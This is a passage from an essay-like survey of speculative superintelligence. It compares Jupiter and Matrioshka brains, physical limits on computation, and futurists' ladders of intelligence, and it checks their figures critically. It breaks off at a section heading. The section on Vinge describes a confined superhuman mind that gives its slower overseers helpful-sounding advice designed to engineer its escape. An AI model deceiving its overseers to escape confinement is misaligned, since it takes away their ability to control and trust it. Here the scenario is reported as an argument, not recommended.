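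Uranos is a swarm of collectors and computers orbiting the Sun at Earth's distance. Its builders use the matter of the planets, apart from hydrogen and helium, and turn 30% of the sunlight into usable power. For Chronos, they collapse a globular cluster, a dense ball of stars, and keep half its mass as quark matter, a substance that may exist in the cores of neutron stars.

| | Zeus | Uranos | Chronos |
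|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 9,000 km | 150 million km | 100 km |
| Mass | 10^25 kg | up to 1.7 × 10^26 kg | 5 × 10^35 kg |
| Operations per second | 10^49 | 10^51 | 10^85 |
| Memory, in bits | 10^47 | 10^52 | 5 × 10^61 |
| Delay ratio S | 4 × 10^10 | 6.7 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^20 |
| Power, in watts | 10^10 | 3 × 10^25 | 10^39 |
| Bit erasures per second | 2.6 × 10^32 | 7.9 × 10^45 | 7 × 10^53 |

Chronos ranks first, Uranos second and Zeus last in speed, memory, mass and power. Uranos has the largest radius and Chronos the smallest, although Chronos has by far the most computing capacity. If a low S is better, because it lets a machine's parts work more closely together, the order is Zeus, Uranos, Chronos. Uranos ranks last in operations per watt, since Zeus does nearly everything reversibly and uses hardly any power. Zeus would rank below present-day humanity on the Kardashev scale.

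The values of S are easier to grasp if each computing step is scaled to last as long as a neuron's, a thousandth of a second. On that timescale, a signal from the far side of Zeus would take more than a year to arrive. One from the far side of Uranos would take about 21,000 years, and one across Chronos, the smallest of the three machines, would take nearly ten billion years.

Several figures in Sandberg's paper contradict each other. He writes that Uranos can erase 10^22 times as many bits as Zeus, but the two figures in the table give a ratio of about 3 × 10^13, some 300 million times smaller.

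He also gives Zeus 5 × 10^37 grains, but dividing the volume of the surface layer by the volume of one grain gives about 5 × 10^28, as does his formula for the cables. At 10^12 steps per second each, those grains perform 5 × 10^40 operations per second instead of 10^49. He gives Uranos 10^39 grains of the same type, which would weigh more than ten Suns even if they were no denser than water, whereas the planets supply less than a ten-thousandth of one Sun. With the matter available, Uranos could manage about 6 × 10^45 operations per second. He notes that each grain would probably contain many processors, which could raise the totals by a factor of up to 10^12. The corrections don't change the order of the three machines, but they lower Zeus by about eight orders of magnitude.

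Chronos, the highest-ranked machine on the list, has a worse problem, because known physics rules it out. Sandberg gives it a mass of 5 × 10^35 kilograms and a radius of 100 kilometres, but by his own formula, that mass becomes a black hole if it fits within a radius of about 740,000 kilometres. He relies on rapid rotation to hold it up. In the formula he quotes, rotation can prevent a black hole only if the angular momentum, divided by the mass and the speed of light, is more than about 370,000 kilometres. Even if all the matter in Chronos circled at the speed of light, that figure could not exceed 100 kilometres. Sandberg also doubted that Chronos would be worth building, since running it would use up the rest of the cluster in about a million years.

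### Bradbury's nested shells

Robert Bradbury, a futurist and technology writer, thought Sandberg's kind of planet-sized ball was the wrong design. The encyclopedia entry *Robert J. Bradbury* dates his alternative to discussions of Jupiter brains in late 1997 and his full manuscript to July 1999. In *Matrioshka Brains*, Bradbury (1999) warns that nobody has peer reviewed the document and that readers should believe or cite it only if they can convince themselves of its accuracy.

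A Matrioshka brain, named after Russian nesting dolls, consists of several shells of computers orbiting a star. The innermost shell runs on starlight and gives off heat. The next shell, farther out and cooler, runs on that heat and gives off its own, and so on until the outermost shell is nearly as cold as space. Each shell uses the computing material that works best at its temperature, so the builders can use more of the elements in a solar system.

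In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, a post to the list, Bradbury (1999) called Jupiter brains "an obsolete concept". He argued that a planet-sized object would melt if it used all the power of a star, and that a solid one would waste most of its energy pumping coolant. He thought a single shell used about 30% of the starlight and that nesting shells could raise this to 80 or 90%. He claimed that a Matrioshka brain would have 10^15 to 10^16 times the "thought capacity" of the entire human population.

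The post does not derive this figure, but it can be checked roughly using the 1999 population of about six billion. With Moravec's 10^14 operations per second for each brain and the lower end of Bradbury's claim, the machine would perform 6 × 10^38 operations per second. With the top of Merkle's range, 10^16, and the higher end of the claim, it would perform 6 × 10^41. To run on the Sun's power, it would need to perform between about 1.6 × 10^12 and 1.6 × 10^15 operations per joule. Nvidia's $1,999 graphics card, which draws up to 575 watts, performs about 1.8 × 10^11 operations per joule. The machine's hardware would therefore have to be between nine and nine thousand times more efficient than that card, which is a small challenge compared with surrounding a star.

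"Thought capacity" is the doubtful part, because Bradbury's machine, like Kurzweil's computer equal to all human brains, could be an enormous crowd of minds rather than a single mind that surpasses human ones. Sandberg's estimate for a computer built around the same star from the same planets is also at least a billion times higher than Bradbury's. Sandberg counted how fast the hardware could switch if nearly every step were reversible, while the check above assumes that every operation uses energy.

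At the end of his post, despite its title, Bradbury grants that a Jupiter brain might solve a limited set of problems fastest. He claims only that nested shells suit the largest problems and thoughts. Five months later, in a post headed *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail* (1999), he went further, writing that the best architecture depends a lot on the type of problem "you are 'thinking' about". He also agreed with another subscriber that a larger brain thinks more slowly and that growth brings diminishing returns.

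### The one-kilogram computer

Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked how much computing one kilogram of matter could possibly do. Sandberg had already used a preprint of Lloyd's paper, *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, which *Nature* published in 2000. Lloyd imagines the kilogram in a volume of one litre, about the size of a laptop, with all its mass available as energy.

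A 1998 theorem by the physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin limits the computer's speed. A system with energy E can pass through at most 4E/h distinguishable states per second, where h is Planck's constant. One kilogram has an energy of 9 × 10^16 joules, so the computer can perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, four times the rate that Bremermann's formula gives. The computer's entropy determines its memory, which is largest when the energy takes the form of radiation at several hundred million degrees. One litre of this radiation would store 2.13 × 10^31 bits. Lloyd presented the machine as a theoretical limit, and nobody knows how to build one.

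The laptop at Lloyd's limit performs about half as many operations per second as Sandberg claimed for Uranos, the computer around a star. But if Uranos has one processor per grain, the laptop is nearly a hundred thousand times faster than the available matter would allow Uranos to be. Uranos has 10^52 bits of memory, about 10^20 times as many as the laptop, so which machine ranks higher can depend on whether speed or memory is measured.

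Compressing the laptop makes it less spread out but not faster, because the limit on its speed depends on energy, not volume. Each bit at Lloyd's limit flips about 2.5 × 10^19 times per second, and light takes about a third of a billionth of a second to cross ten centimetres, so S is around 10^10. If the kilogram shrinks until it becomes a black hole, a bit takes as long to flip as light takes to cross the hole, and S falls to about 1. By Sandberg's summary, such a hole would hold about 10^16 bits and last about 10^-19 seconds, in which time it would perform about 10^31 operations and release all its energy, equal to about twenty million tonnes of TNT. This assumes that information can get out of a black hole, which physicists still disputed when he wrote.

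Two computers with the same mass and the same number of operations per second can therefore differ by a factor of ten billion in how closely their parts can work together.

### Delay

Whether that difference matters depends on the task. Zeus's many processors speed up work that divides into independent parts, but they don't help when each step needs the result of the one before. A single grain of Zeus, taking a step every trillionth of a second, finishes 10^18 such dependent steps in twelve days. If successive steps need data from opposite sides of the planet, each waits about 0.04 seconds for a signal, and the calculation takes more than a billion years. But Zeus can try 10^18 separate passwords almost at once by giving each grain at most one.

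One forum critic concluded that signal delay rules out Jupiter brains. The critic argued that storage grows with mass but efficiency falls as the radius grows, so a computer ten billion times smaller than a planet would probably be better. A defender replied that light takes only 22 milliseconds to cross the Earth (it takes about 42 for the full diameter). The critic answered that this is short only for a mind as slow as a human one. A mind running a million times faster would experience 42 milliseconds as about half a day.

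The critic also said that the brains of humans, elephants and whales had each stopped growing at about the same size, and took this as evidence of diminishing returns. This is poor evidence, since a sperm whale's brain is nearly six times as heavy as a human's. The argument about speed is better, but the critic accepted that enormous data centres full of separate AIs made sense. Signal delay rules out a single planet-sized mind that thinks as a unit at the full speed of its parts, but not a planet-sized population of small fast minds, or one large mind that thinks slowly.

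Sandberg had calculated that a mind like a human's, which acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, could extend about 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it below human speed. Zeus would fit within that distance. He also thought that larger minds might be organised in levels, as human brains are. People pull a hand away from a hot stove before they are aware of the heat, because low-level systems react quickly and slower ones step in later. A mind with many more levels might respond quickly at the bottom, reflect slowly at the top, and still experience itself as one. This is plausible, but the human brain has an S of about 1 and Zeus has an S of 4 × 10^10, and nobody has shown that a mind would stay unified across that increase.

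Jeff Davis, the subscriber to whom Bradbury was replying, concluded that if growth slows thought, there should be a size that best balances speed and depth of thought, and a mind that reached it would stop growing. Bradbury found this "difficult to predict". He suspected that survival required less depth than dealing with other minds, and suggested that minds that could simulate variants of themselves internally might not need to reproduce. If Davis was right, an advanced mind might be smaller than a less advanced one that had grown past the best size, and a ranking by size would wrongly put the larger mind higher.

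Slowness also matters less if time is plentiful. Sandberg describes a scenario that Freeman Dyson published in 1979, in which life in an expanding, cooling universe thinks ever more slowly and uses ever less energy per thought, so that a finite supply of energy is enough for an unlimited number of thoughts. The slowest mind would eventually do the most computing, though it would rank last by operations per second. Sandberg adds that the scenario may fail if the universe's expansion accelerates, and that a mind confined to a finite region would eventually have to repeat its earlier states.

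### Heat, and whether nesting helps

Bradbury's main argument against Jupiter brains was the difficulty of cooling them. Drexler had designed computers made of molecular rods that slide past one another, and had calculated that a solid block of them would release about 10^12 watts per cubic metre, more than any coolant could remove. Bradbury reported that even a one-cubic-centimetre version would use tens of per cent of its 100,000 watts to circulate coolant. He thought a planet-sized one would use more than 99.999% of its power this way. He showed no calculation for this figure, but the share does rise with size, because coolant in a larger body has farther to travel and more heat to carry. Zeus avoids the problem by using almost no power, which limits it to nearly reversible computing.

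Matrioshka brains also drew an objection about heat from Wei Dai, a computer engineer best known for his work on cryptography. He wrote to the list that the design was highly inefficient because each computing element polluted all the others with waste heat. Bradbury (1999), in *Reversible computing & MBrains*, replied that his shells radiate heat only outwards, where the next shell uses it. Dai had also proposed a supercooled core that would compute without erasing any bits and send its unwanted bits to be erased at the edge of the civilisation or around black holes. Bradbury found the use of black holes "very interesting", but doubted the supercooled core, since cooling anything below the temperature of space takes a great deal of energy.

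Jason Wright, an astronomer at Pennsylvania State University, later worked out the thermodynamics. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, begins with a single shell whose computers erase bits at the Landauer limit. A shell at temperature T, around a star with surface temperature T* and power output L, can perform

r = (4/3) × L / (k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T*)

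calculations per second. A colder shell does more, because each erasure costs less. The factor of 4/3 comes from the pressure of light, which lets radiation carry away more entropy than the same energy would as ordinary heat.

An example shows why nesting shells adds no computation. Suppose a star is at 6,000 kelvin, an inner shell at 1,000 and an outer shell at 100, with each difference in the formula multiplied by 6,000 to give whole numbers. The inner shell contributes 6 − 1 = 5. The outer shell receives light at 1,000 kelvin and contributes 60 − 6 = 54, for a total of 59. An outer shell alone, receiving starlight directly, gives the same total, 60 − 1 = 59. If the engines that power the computers are less than perfect, Wright finds that inner shells reduce the total.

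Wright also addresses the disagreement between Dai and Bradbury. A warm shell naturally radiates inwards as well as outwards, so Bradbury could not just assume that heat flows one way. Wright supposes that each shell has optical circulators, devices that send light on a different path depending on its direction of travel, which could in principle make Bradbury's one-way flow possible. Even then, the nested design gains nothing at the Landauer limit, where it is best to do all the erasing in the coldest place, much as Dai had suggested.

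Matrioshka brains benefit more from nesting when their computers are less efficient. If each operation uses a fixed amount of energy at any temperature, far above the Landauer limit, the same energy can do useful work again in every shell it passes through. Wright calculates that five shells, at temperatures from 1,000 down to 10 kelvin, could together do work equal to 3.56 times the star's output, compared with at most about 1 times for a single shell. An infinite number of shells between the same temperatures would reach only 5.4 times. Today's computers, which use about a billion times the Landauer limit, are inefficient in this way, as are Drexler's rods if their friction does not depend on temperature. Nesting would therefore increase the work done by the hardware Bradbury had in mind by a factor of three or four, about half a step on a logarithmic scale.

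Adding matter helps even less. Wright finds that the number of calculations a complete shell performs at the Landauer limit grows only as the fourth root of its mass. Doubling the mass adds about 20%, and a tenfold increase in computing takes ten thousand times the mass. Builders with too little matter to surround a star should put what they have as close to it as the machinery can bear, because catching more light adds more computing than running colder does. Sandberg had calculated that the ideal shell for erasing bits would lie 629 light-hours from the Sun, and dismissed it as impractical. Wright's results give another reason to expect small, hot shells, which compute much more per tonne.

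A lack of energy might also stop the growth of computing long before anyone surrounds a star with computers. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes a working paper on computing in the dusty wind of a dying star. The paper treats energy as a further obstacle to the singularity, because AI would have to become superhuman before computing ran out of the energy it needs to grow.

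### Software and mathematics

Sandberg says he considered direct computing power and largely left out software and mathematics. He notes that a full treatment would also need to cover, among other things, problems that no computer can solve, problems that take impossibly long, the difficulty of writing correct programs, and the limits on acquiring information and acting on the world.

Some of these limits reduce the practical difference between his machines. Suppose a computer has to find the best selection from a collection of objects by trying every selection, at one operation each. Every extra object doubles the work. In a year, Zeus could handle 187 objects if it really performed 10^49 operations per second. Chronos, at 10^36 times the speed, could handle 307. A clever method that avoids most of the combinations would help more than upgrading from Zeus to Chronos. Bremermann had made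 much the same point about chess in 1962.

Other limits do not depend on speed. No computer of any size can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, and the only way around this that Sandberg mentions is a machine that receives messages from its own future. Software is a more ordinary obstacle. Zeus, a cold ball of diamond containing a great many switches, would need a program, and the physics does not explain how to write one. Sandberg thought that limits of this kind might be more fundamental than the physical ones, and could make some of his giant computers uneconomical even if somebody could build them.

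## Futurists' ladders of superintelligence, 1993–2014

Sandberg and Bradbury could estimate how many bits a ball of diamond or a shell of computers would hold, but not what kind of mind would run on it. Other futurists named levels of intelligence above the human one and tried to explain how a mind could rise from one level to the next. Nearly all of their explanations involve more computing, but most also require something else, such as better design, new wiring or a theory of how brains work.

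### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Turing, supplied the argument that many of the later ladders rely on. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could do the same. Good argued that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention they needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

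In Good's argument, a mind moves up a level because a better designer made it. His definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not mention size. Much of his paper is about how the brain stores meanings and memories, which he explained by groups of neurons that tend to fire together. He held that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both.

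The argument shows that each machine can improve on the one before, but the improvements might get smaller. Suppose the first redesign adds half as much ability as the original machine had, the next adds a quarter, the one after that an eighth, and so on. Each machine is better than the last, but none ever reaches twice the original's ability. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink that fast, which Good's definition cannot guarantee.

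### Vinge and the fast dog

Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, adopted Good's argument and divided superhuman intelligence into two kinds. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) calls a human-like mind that simply runs faster "weak superhumanity". He introduced the idea to answer Drexler, who had suggested that people could safely confine superhuman machines and study their results. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years, he argues, the prisoner would surely think of helpful-sounding advice that led to an escape.

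Vinge argues that "strong superhumanity" would be more than a mind running faster. He doubts that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed, would gain any human insight even from a thousand years of "doggy living", though he adds that cleverly rewiring it first might change the result. On his account, only a change in structure can move a mind to a higher level.

The example is convincing about dogs. The hundreds of millions of dogs alive today together live through far more than a thousand years every day, and none has worked out arithmetic. But these are separate, short lives, and a single dog that remembered all of them might do a little better.

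What the example implies about people is less clear. A person can write down a result, return to it a year later, and learn a method that nobody knew before. Dogs cannot, so people may already have passed the point at which extra time starts to help. Or there may be insights that no amount of human thinking would reach. The example cannot settle the question, because anyone looking for what human minds lack has to use a human mind to do it.

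Vinge says it is hard to describe strong superhumanity precisely. He expects such minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem. These are changes in organisation, but he also thinks size matters, because a mind of fixed capacity cannot live for ever. After a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop", so an immortal mind has to keep growing, and it may end up with little fellow-feeling for the person it once was.

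Vinge still based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He expected superhuman intelligence by about 2023, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a few suspected that single neurons compute far more than people usually assume, which would leave computers up to ten billion times too weak. If the doubters were right, Vinge wrote, engineers would have very powerful hardware, but nothing would "wake up", and computers would stop improving because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing them. Unlike most of the other ladders, his theory could therefore be shown to be wrong.

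One contributor to *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity* called it a "belief" that a rapid increase in machines' ability to calculate would magnify human knowledge and power equally. He then said he believed in a coming singularity because the alternative was "too awful to accept".

### De Garis's artilects

Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence imagined only the weak kind. Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who tried to build artificial brains, imagined machines as far above people as people are above insects, a comparison he based mainly on numbers. He called these machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) predicted that they would raise the main political issue of the century. He developed the forecast in *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a draft of the book he published in 2005.

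A short conference paper with the same title, de Garis's *The Artilect War*, contains the calculation. De Garis puts the brain at 10^16 bit flips per second, multiplying connections by signalling rate as Merkle had done. A hand-held object contains about 10^24 atoms. If each atom stored a bit and could switch in 10^-15 seconds, the object would manage 10^39 flips per second, which de Garis gives as roughly 10^40. He puts an artilect the size of an asteroid at 10^52, or 10^36 times the human brain. (The 2001 draft gives an asteroid 10^40 atoms, and at the same switching speed these would make 10^55 flips, a thousand times as many.)

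The numbers depend on storing one bit per atom, which de Garis expected to be possible by about 2020. Commercial memory still uses many thousands of atoms per bit. The numbers also depend on reversible computing that gives off no heat, which he thought would remove any limit on the machine's size. Sandberg's delay ratio suggests that communication delays would still limit it. Light takes 33 millionths of a second to cross ten kilometres, and each atom could switch 33 billion times in that time. An artilect ten kilometres across would therefore be about as poorly connected as Zeus, Sandberg's planet-sized computer.

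De Garis reports that colleagues accused him of assuming that memory and computing are enough for intelligence. He replies that they may be right, but it makes little difference. He argues that a pregnant woman's body turns food into a baby that becomes intelligent and conscious, so matter can be arranged to think, and sooner or later science will learn to copy the arrangement. This answers people who say that no artificial mind is possible, but it does not support his much larger claim, since a successful copy of the human brain would be only as intelligent as a human.

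He is also more careful in the conference paper than in his slogans. He writes that the fastest supercomputers were already close to the brain's 10^16 flips per second, yet were far from intelligent by human standards. An artilect would be godlike only "if the artilect can be made intelligent", and for that he relies on a future "intelligence theory". The theory would explain why some people are cleverer than others and show how to make something cleverer still. Human intelligence would be one data point in it. Without that theory, nobody knows how 10^36 times as much computing would affect a mind's intelligence.

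De Garis predicts that people will fight over whether to build these machines and that billions will die. The "Cosmists" will want to build them as a kind of scientific religion. The "Terrans" will fear extermination and will strike first, before artilects exist and can defend themselves. "Cyborgs" will try to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, and the Terrans will treat them as enemies too. De Garis sees little long-run difference between cyborgs and artilects, since a person's 10^10 neurons (his figure in the draft) are negligible beside an asteroid's 10^40 atoms.

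His evidence for this number is a graph of war deaths that shows a million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. Three wars are very little to extrapolate from. He also cites votes he takes at his talks, where audiences split roughly evenly on building artilects. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a post to the Extropians list, Finney (1997) compared the forecast with Moravec's prediction that machines would move into space and leave the Earth in peace for a time.

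De Garis also gives an unusually plain example of the superiority claim in the draft. He imagines Cosmist leaders who would sacrifice a billion people to build one artilect, because to them it is worth "trillions of trillions of trillions" of humans. That is 10^36, exactly the ratio of bit flips. By the same reasoning, the supercomputer El Capitan, with 1.7 × 10^18 operations per second, would be worth about 170 people, and it is hard to imagine anyone accepting that exchange. De Garis says he shares the Cosmists' awe and the Terrans' fear, but he does not explain why a count of operations should measure what a life is worth.

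### Kurzweil's six epochs

De Garis and Kurzweil took opposite sides in a BBC programme, *Human V2.0*. Both assumed that machines would far surpass people, but they disagreed about whether the outcome would be good.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil divides the whole history of the universe into six epochs according to where information resides:

1. in the structure of atoms and molecules
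2. in DNA
3. in the nerve patterns of brains
4. in the hardware and software of machines
5. in a merger of human and machine intelligence
6. in matter and energy throughout the universe, which "wakes up"

Each epoch uses its own methods to produce the next, as evolution produced brains and brains produced computers. The first four epochs differ in kind. A bacterium does not become a brain by accumulating more DNA, and some plants have far more DNA than people do.

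Kurzweil describes the later epochs in numbers. He dates the Singularity to 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a single year will be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". He assumes that $1,000 will by then buy 10^26 calculations per second, his figure for the whole human race (his own appendix puts this price in about 2049). If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, it buys a billion times as much. Kurzweil expects engineers to obtain the software by studying the brain in detail, but that would teach them how to match the brain, and the factor of a billion still comes from the price of computing.

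Kurzweil treats computing power as a function of mass and of how efficiently that mass computes. Once engineers have made a kilogram of matter compute as fast as physics allows, they can add computing only by using more kilograms. Intelligence therefore has to spread outwards from the Earth in the last epoch, when "the universe wakes up". Kurzweil hopes that it may find a way round the speed of light. If it doesn't, signals will take up to a hundred thousand years to cross a mind as big as a galaxy, and the universe will contain a great many separate minds instead of a single one.

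### Levels and brain sizes in Orion's Arm

The most detailed ladder comes from Orion's Arm, an online fictional setting that borrowed Lem's word "toposophic". Volunteers write its encyclopedia as if from a distant future. Its *Singularity Levels* runs from ordinary thinking beings, below the first level, to S6, the greatest of the machine minds that lesser beings regard as gods. The scale measures creative problem-solving, among other qualities. Fractions such as 1.1 and 1.2 mark gradual progress, but each whole number marks a leap that requires "fundamentally new" forms of thought as well as new hardware. Minds below a leap cannot predict its results. These leaps resemble the barriers in Lem's *Golem XIV* more than Kurzweil's smooth curves.

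Orion's Arm's *Toposophic Level and Brain Size* nevertheless lists the typical mass and speed of a mind at each of the lower levels. The last column here gives the ratio of the two.

| Level | Typical mind | Mass | Operations per second | Operations per second per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | near-baseline human | 1.5 kg | 10^18 | 7 × 10^17 |
| S1 | a cube 25 cm across | 55 kg | 1.6 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^20 |
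| S2 | about a cubic metre of processors in a 50-metre structure | 4,031 kg | 5 × 10^27 | 10^24 |
| S3 | a "moon brain" of 2,000 km radius | 7 × 10^21 kg | 3 × 10^38 | 4 × 10^16 |

Mass and speed both rise with level. Speed per kilogram rises at first and then falls sharply, so a ranking that divided speed by mass, as Freitas's sentience quotient does, would put the moon-sized god below a human.

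Size appears beside level on the ladder because the two usually increase together when a mind climbs by its own efforts, but size does not define level. With S1 technology, a human-level mind fits into one cubic centimetre, and with S2 technology into a fifth of a cubic millimetre. An S1 mind on S2 hardware occupies a cube 1.5 centimetres across, so a pocket-sized mind can rank above every human in the setting. Size is also one of the few things outsiders can observe. No being can measure the level of a mind above its own, and the gods do not usually reveal theirs, so ordinary scientists can study only gross physical characteristics and must take the rest largely on faith. Scientists faced the same problem with Lem's Honest Annie.

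The story also suggests how differences of quantity and kind might fit together. An S2 mind performs about five billion times as many operations per second as a human, but the part that humans can understand is only about ten million times as capable as a human mind. More than 99 per cent of its processing goes to kinds of thought that have no human equivalent. For an S3 mind, the share humans can understand is about one part in three billion. The numbers are invented, and nothing outside the story supports them.

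Orion's Arm's *Brain Taxonomy* instead sorts the gods by physical form, into moon brains, Jupiter brains, brains as dense as a neutron star, and brains with at least ten times the Sun's mass. Galaxy brains are hypothetical even in the story. These types do not correspond to the levels, since an S4 mind commonly uses several moon-sized bodies or several Jupiter-sized ones. Their order also depends on how size is measured. A neutron star outweighs the Sun but is only about twenty kilometres across, so a brain of this type would rank far above a moon brain by mass and far below it by volume.

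### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) replaces the ladder with three forms that need not come in any particular order. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively far smarter.

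Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence separates the number of minds from the ability of each one, which "thought capacity" had mixed together in Bradbury's and Kurzweil's comparisons with the whole human race. He imagines a planet with today's technology and a million times today's population. If a Newton or an Einstein is born once in ten billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive there at the same time. Its people would make discoveries very quickly, although none of them would be cleverer than people already are.

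Bostrom supports the idea of quality superintelligence with comparisons. Chimpanzees and dolphins lack complex language, and would still lack it if they thought faster or if there were more of them. Some people with normal general intelligence lack one particular mental ability, such as recognising faces, and there may be abilities that every human lacks in the same way. The suggestion is reasonable, but he cannot name any of these abilities, so he cannot say how large the gap is.

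Bostrom then asks how far each form could stand in for the others, separating what a mind can do directly from what it can do by first building something else. When acting directly, the forms are good at different tasks. Speed helps with long chains of steps that must be done in order, having many minds helps with work that can be divided up, and quality might solve problems that the other two could not solve in practice. He doubts, for example, that an office building full of hack writers could have produced the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which a single genius wrote in a cork-lined bedroom.

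Bostrom thinks all three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually develop the technology to create the others. Humans have the same reach if they can build a superintelligence at all. The dog example leaves out this indirect route. A fast human could spend ten thousand years on brain science and then rewire their own brain, which a fast dog would never think of doing. If Bostrom is right, a mind that starts near the human level can climb to a higher level through speed alone. Lem's Golem would disagree, since it regarded every such climb as a gamble. Bostrom's claim also rests on the untested assumption that minds of lower quality can create one of higher quality through patient work.

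In his book, Bostrom treats size mainly as an advantage of machines. If signals must cross a brain and return within a hundredth of a second, a brain made of nerve fibres can fill at most about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic one could fill 6 × 10^17 cubic metres, as much as a dwarf planet. Like Sandberg's limit of 30,000 kilometres, these limits apply only to minds that think as a unit no faster than people do.

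### Smaller and denser as higher

Other futurists reversed the direction, and could draw on the scale of control over ever smaller things in Barrow's book *Impossibility* (1998). Vidal (2010), in *Black Holes*, gives approximate lengths for its levels: BI, objects of human size (1 metre); BII, genes (10^-7 metres); BIII, molecules (10^-9); BIV, atoms (10^-11); BV, atomic nuclei (10^-15); BVI, elementary particles (10^-18); and BΩ, the structure of space and time (10^-35). Barrow placed humanity at about BIV.

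Clément Vidal, a philosopher at the Free University of Brussels, thinks that researchers looking for alien civilisations have overlooked this scale. There are more factors of ten between the size of a human being and the smallest meaningful length than between a human being and the visible universe, so there is more to explore at small scales. He argues that small technology is also cheaper, easier to control and not limited by the speed of light. He concludes that advanced civilisations tend to end up using black holes, the densest objects known, and bases this partly on Freitas's sentience quotient and Lloyd's analysis of the black hole as the ultimate computer.

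Vidal's claim about cost holds for chips but not for the smallest lengths on Barrow's scale. To study lengths of about 10^-18 metres, physicists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, use a ring-shaped accelerator 27 kilometres around. Reaching 10^-35 metres in the same way would take collisions about 10^15 times as energetic. With known methods, studying smaller things takes bigger machines, so a civilization may need to rank high on Kardashev's scale to rank high on Barrow's.

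Vidal discusses a related objection, that efficient civilisations would be too small for anyone to detect. He answers that people have always become more efficient while using more energy, and proposes ranking civilisations on Kardashev's and Barrow's scales together. A civilisation at Type II and BΩ might feed a star to a black hole. Astronomers already know of pairs in which a dense object strips gas from its companion and gives off X-rays, and Vidal suggests that some may be such civilisations. Ordinary gravity explains these pairs well enough, and he admits that it is hard to show that something is artificial if its technology is beyond human understanding.

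De Garis had ranked asteroid-sized machines above hand-held ones, but he then ranked machines with smaller parts above both. In the 2001 draft he imagines "femtolects", whose components are the quarks inside atomic nuclei. These parts would be a million times closer together than molecules, so signals between them would take a millionth of the time, and the same volume would hold 10^18 times as many parts. Multiplied together, these factors would make femtolects 10^24 times faster than artilects. He expects the two kinds to fight a "scaling war", as people and artilects did.

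The comparison changes if the two machines have equal mass instead of equal volume. A cubic centimetre of nuclear matter weighs about 230 million tonnes, and nearly all of the gain in component density comes from that extra weight. Carbon contains only 36 quarks per atom, however tightly it is packed. At equal mass, the femtolect's advantage is 36 times a million, or about 4 × 10^7. De Garis's reversal is mostly his old ranking by mass, since he expects large femtolects to resemble neutron stars and weigh as much as the Sun.

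Centauri Dreams' *SETI at the Particle Level* (2014) reports that he later went further and suggested that whole civilisations may live inside volumes "the size of nucleons or smaller". He recommended searching for intelligence within particles, and asked why all particles of one type are perfect copies of each other. That sameness counts against his idea, because a memory has to be able to differ from other memories, and physicists have found no such differences between electrons. If each electron carried even one bit of its own, there would be two varieties of electron, twice as many could share each place in an atom, and chemistry would be quite different.

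De Garis suggests that astronomers may see no other civilisations because advanced minds shrink. *Answering Fermi's Paradox* (2001), an essay on Kurzweil's website, explains their apparent absence by supposing that artilects find biological creatures too dull to contact. The galaxy would look empty in either case, and also if no other civilisations existed.

### The ladders compared

| Author | What the ranking measures | Degree or kind? | Stated evidence |
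|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Ability in all intellectual work, including design | Degree; he names no levels beyond the first | An argument from the definition |
| Vinge | Speed, then the mind's organisation | Degree for weak superhumanity, kind for strong | The dog, and the gap between humans and animals |
| De Garis | Bit flips per second, from larger machines or smaller parts | Degree, although he calls the top godlike | Moore's law, counts of atoms, and the existence of human brains |
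| Kurzweil | Where information resides, then calculations per second | Kind in the early epochs, degree in the late ones | Past trends in evolution and in the price of computing |
| Orion's Arm | Creative problem-solving, with typical hardware listed | Kind between levels, degree within them | None, since it is fiction |
| Bostrom | Speed, number of minds, or quality | Degree for speed and number, kind for quality | Comparisons with animals and with people who lack one ability |
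| Barrow | The smallest thing a civilisation can manipulate | Kind of object, in order of length | The progress of technology towards smaller things |
| Vidal | Energy use combined with Barrow's scale | Degree for energy; Barrow's levels for size | The same trend, the physics of black holes, and X-ray-emitting pairs of stars as possible cases |

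## Critics of a single scale of intelligence, 1981–2021

Good, de Garis and Kurzweil disagreed about how a mind reaches a higher level, but all of them assumed that one mind can be higher than another. From 1981, a different group of critics questioned this assumption. They asked whether any two minds can be ranked by intelligence, as any two objects can be ranked by weight, and set aside the question of whether machines can think.

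### Intelligence as one number

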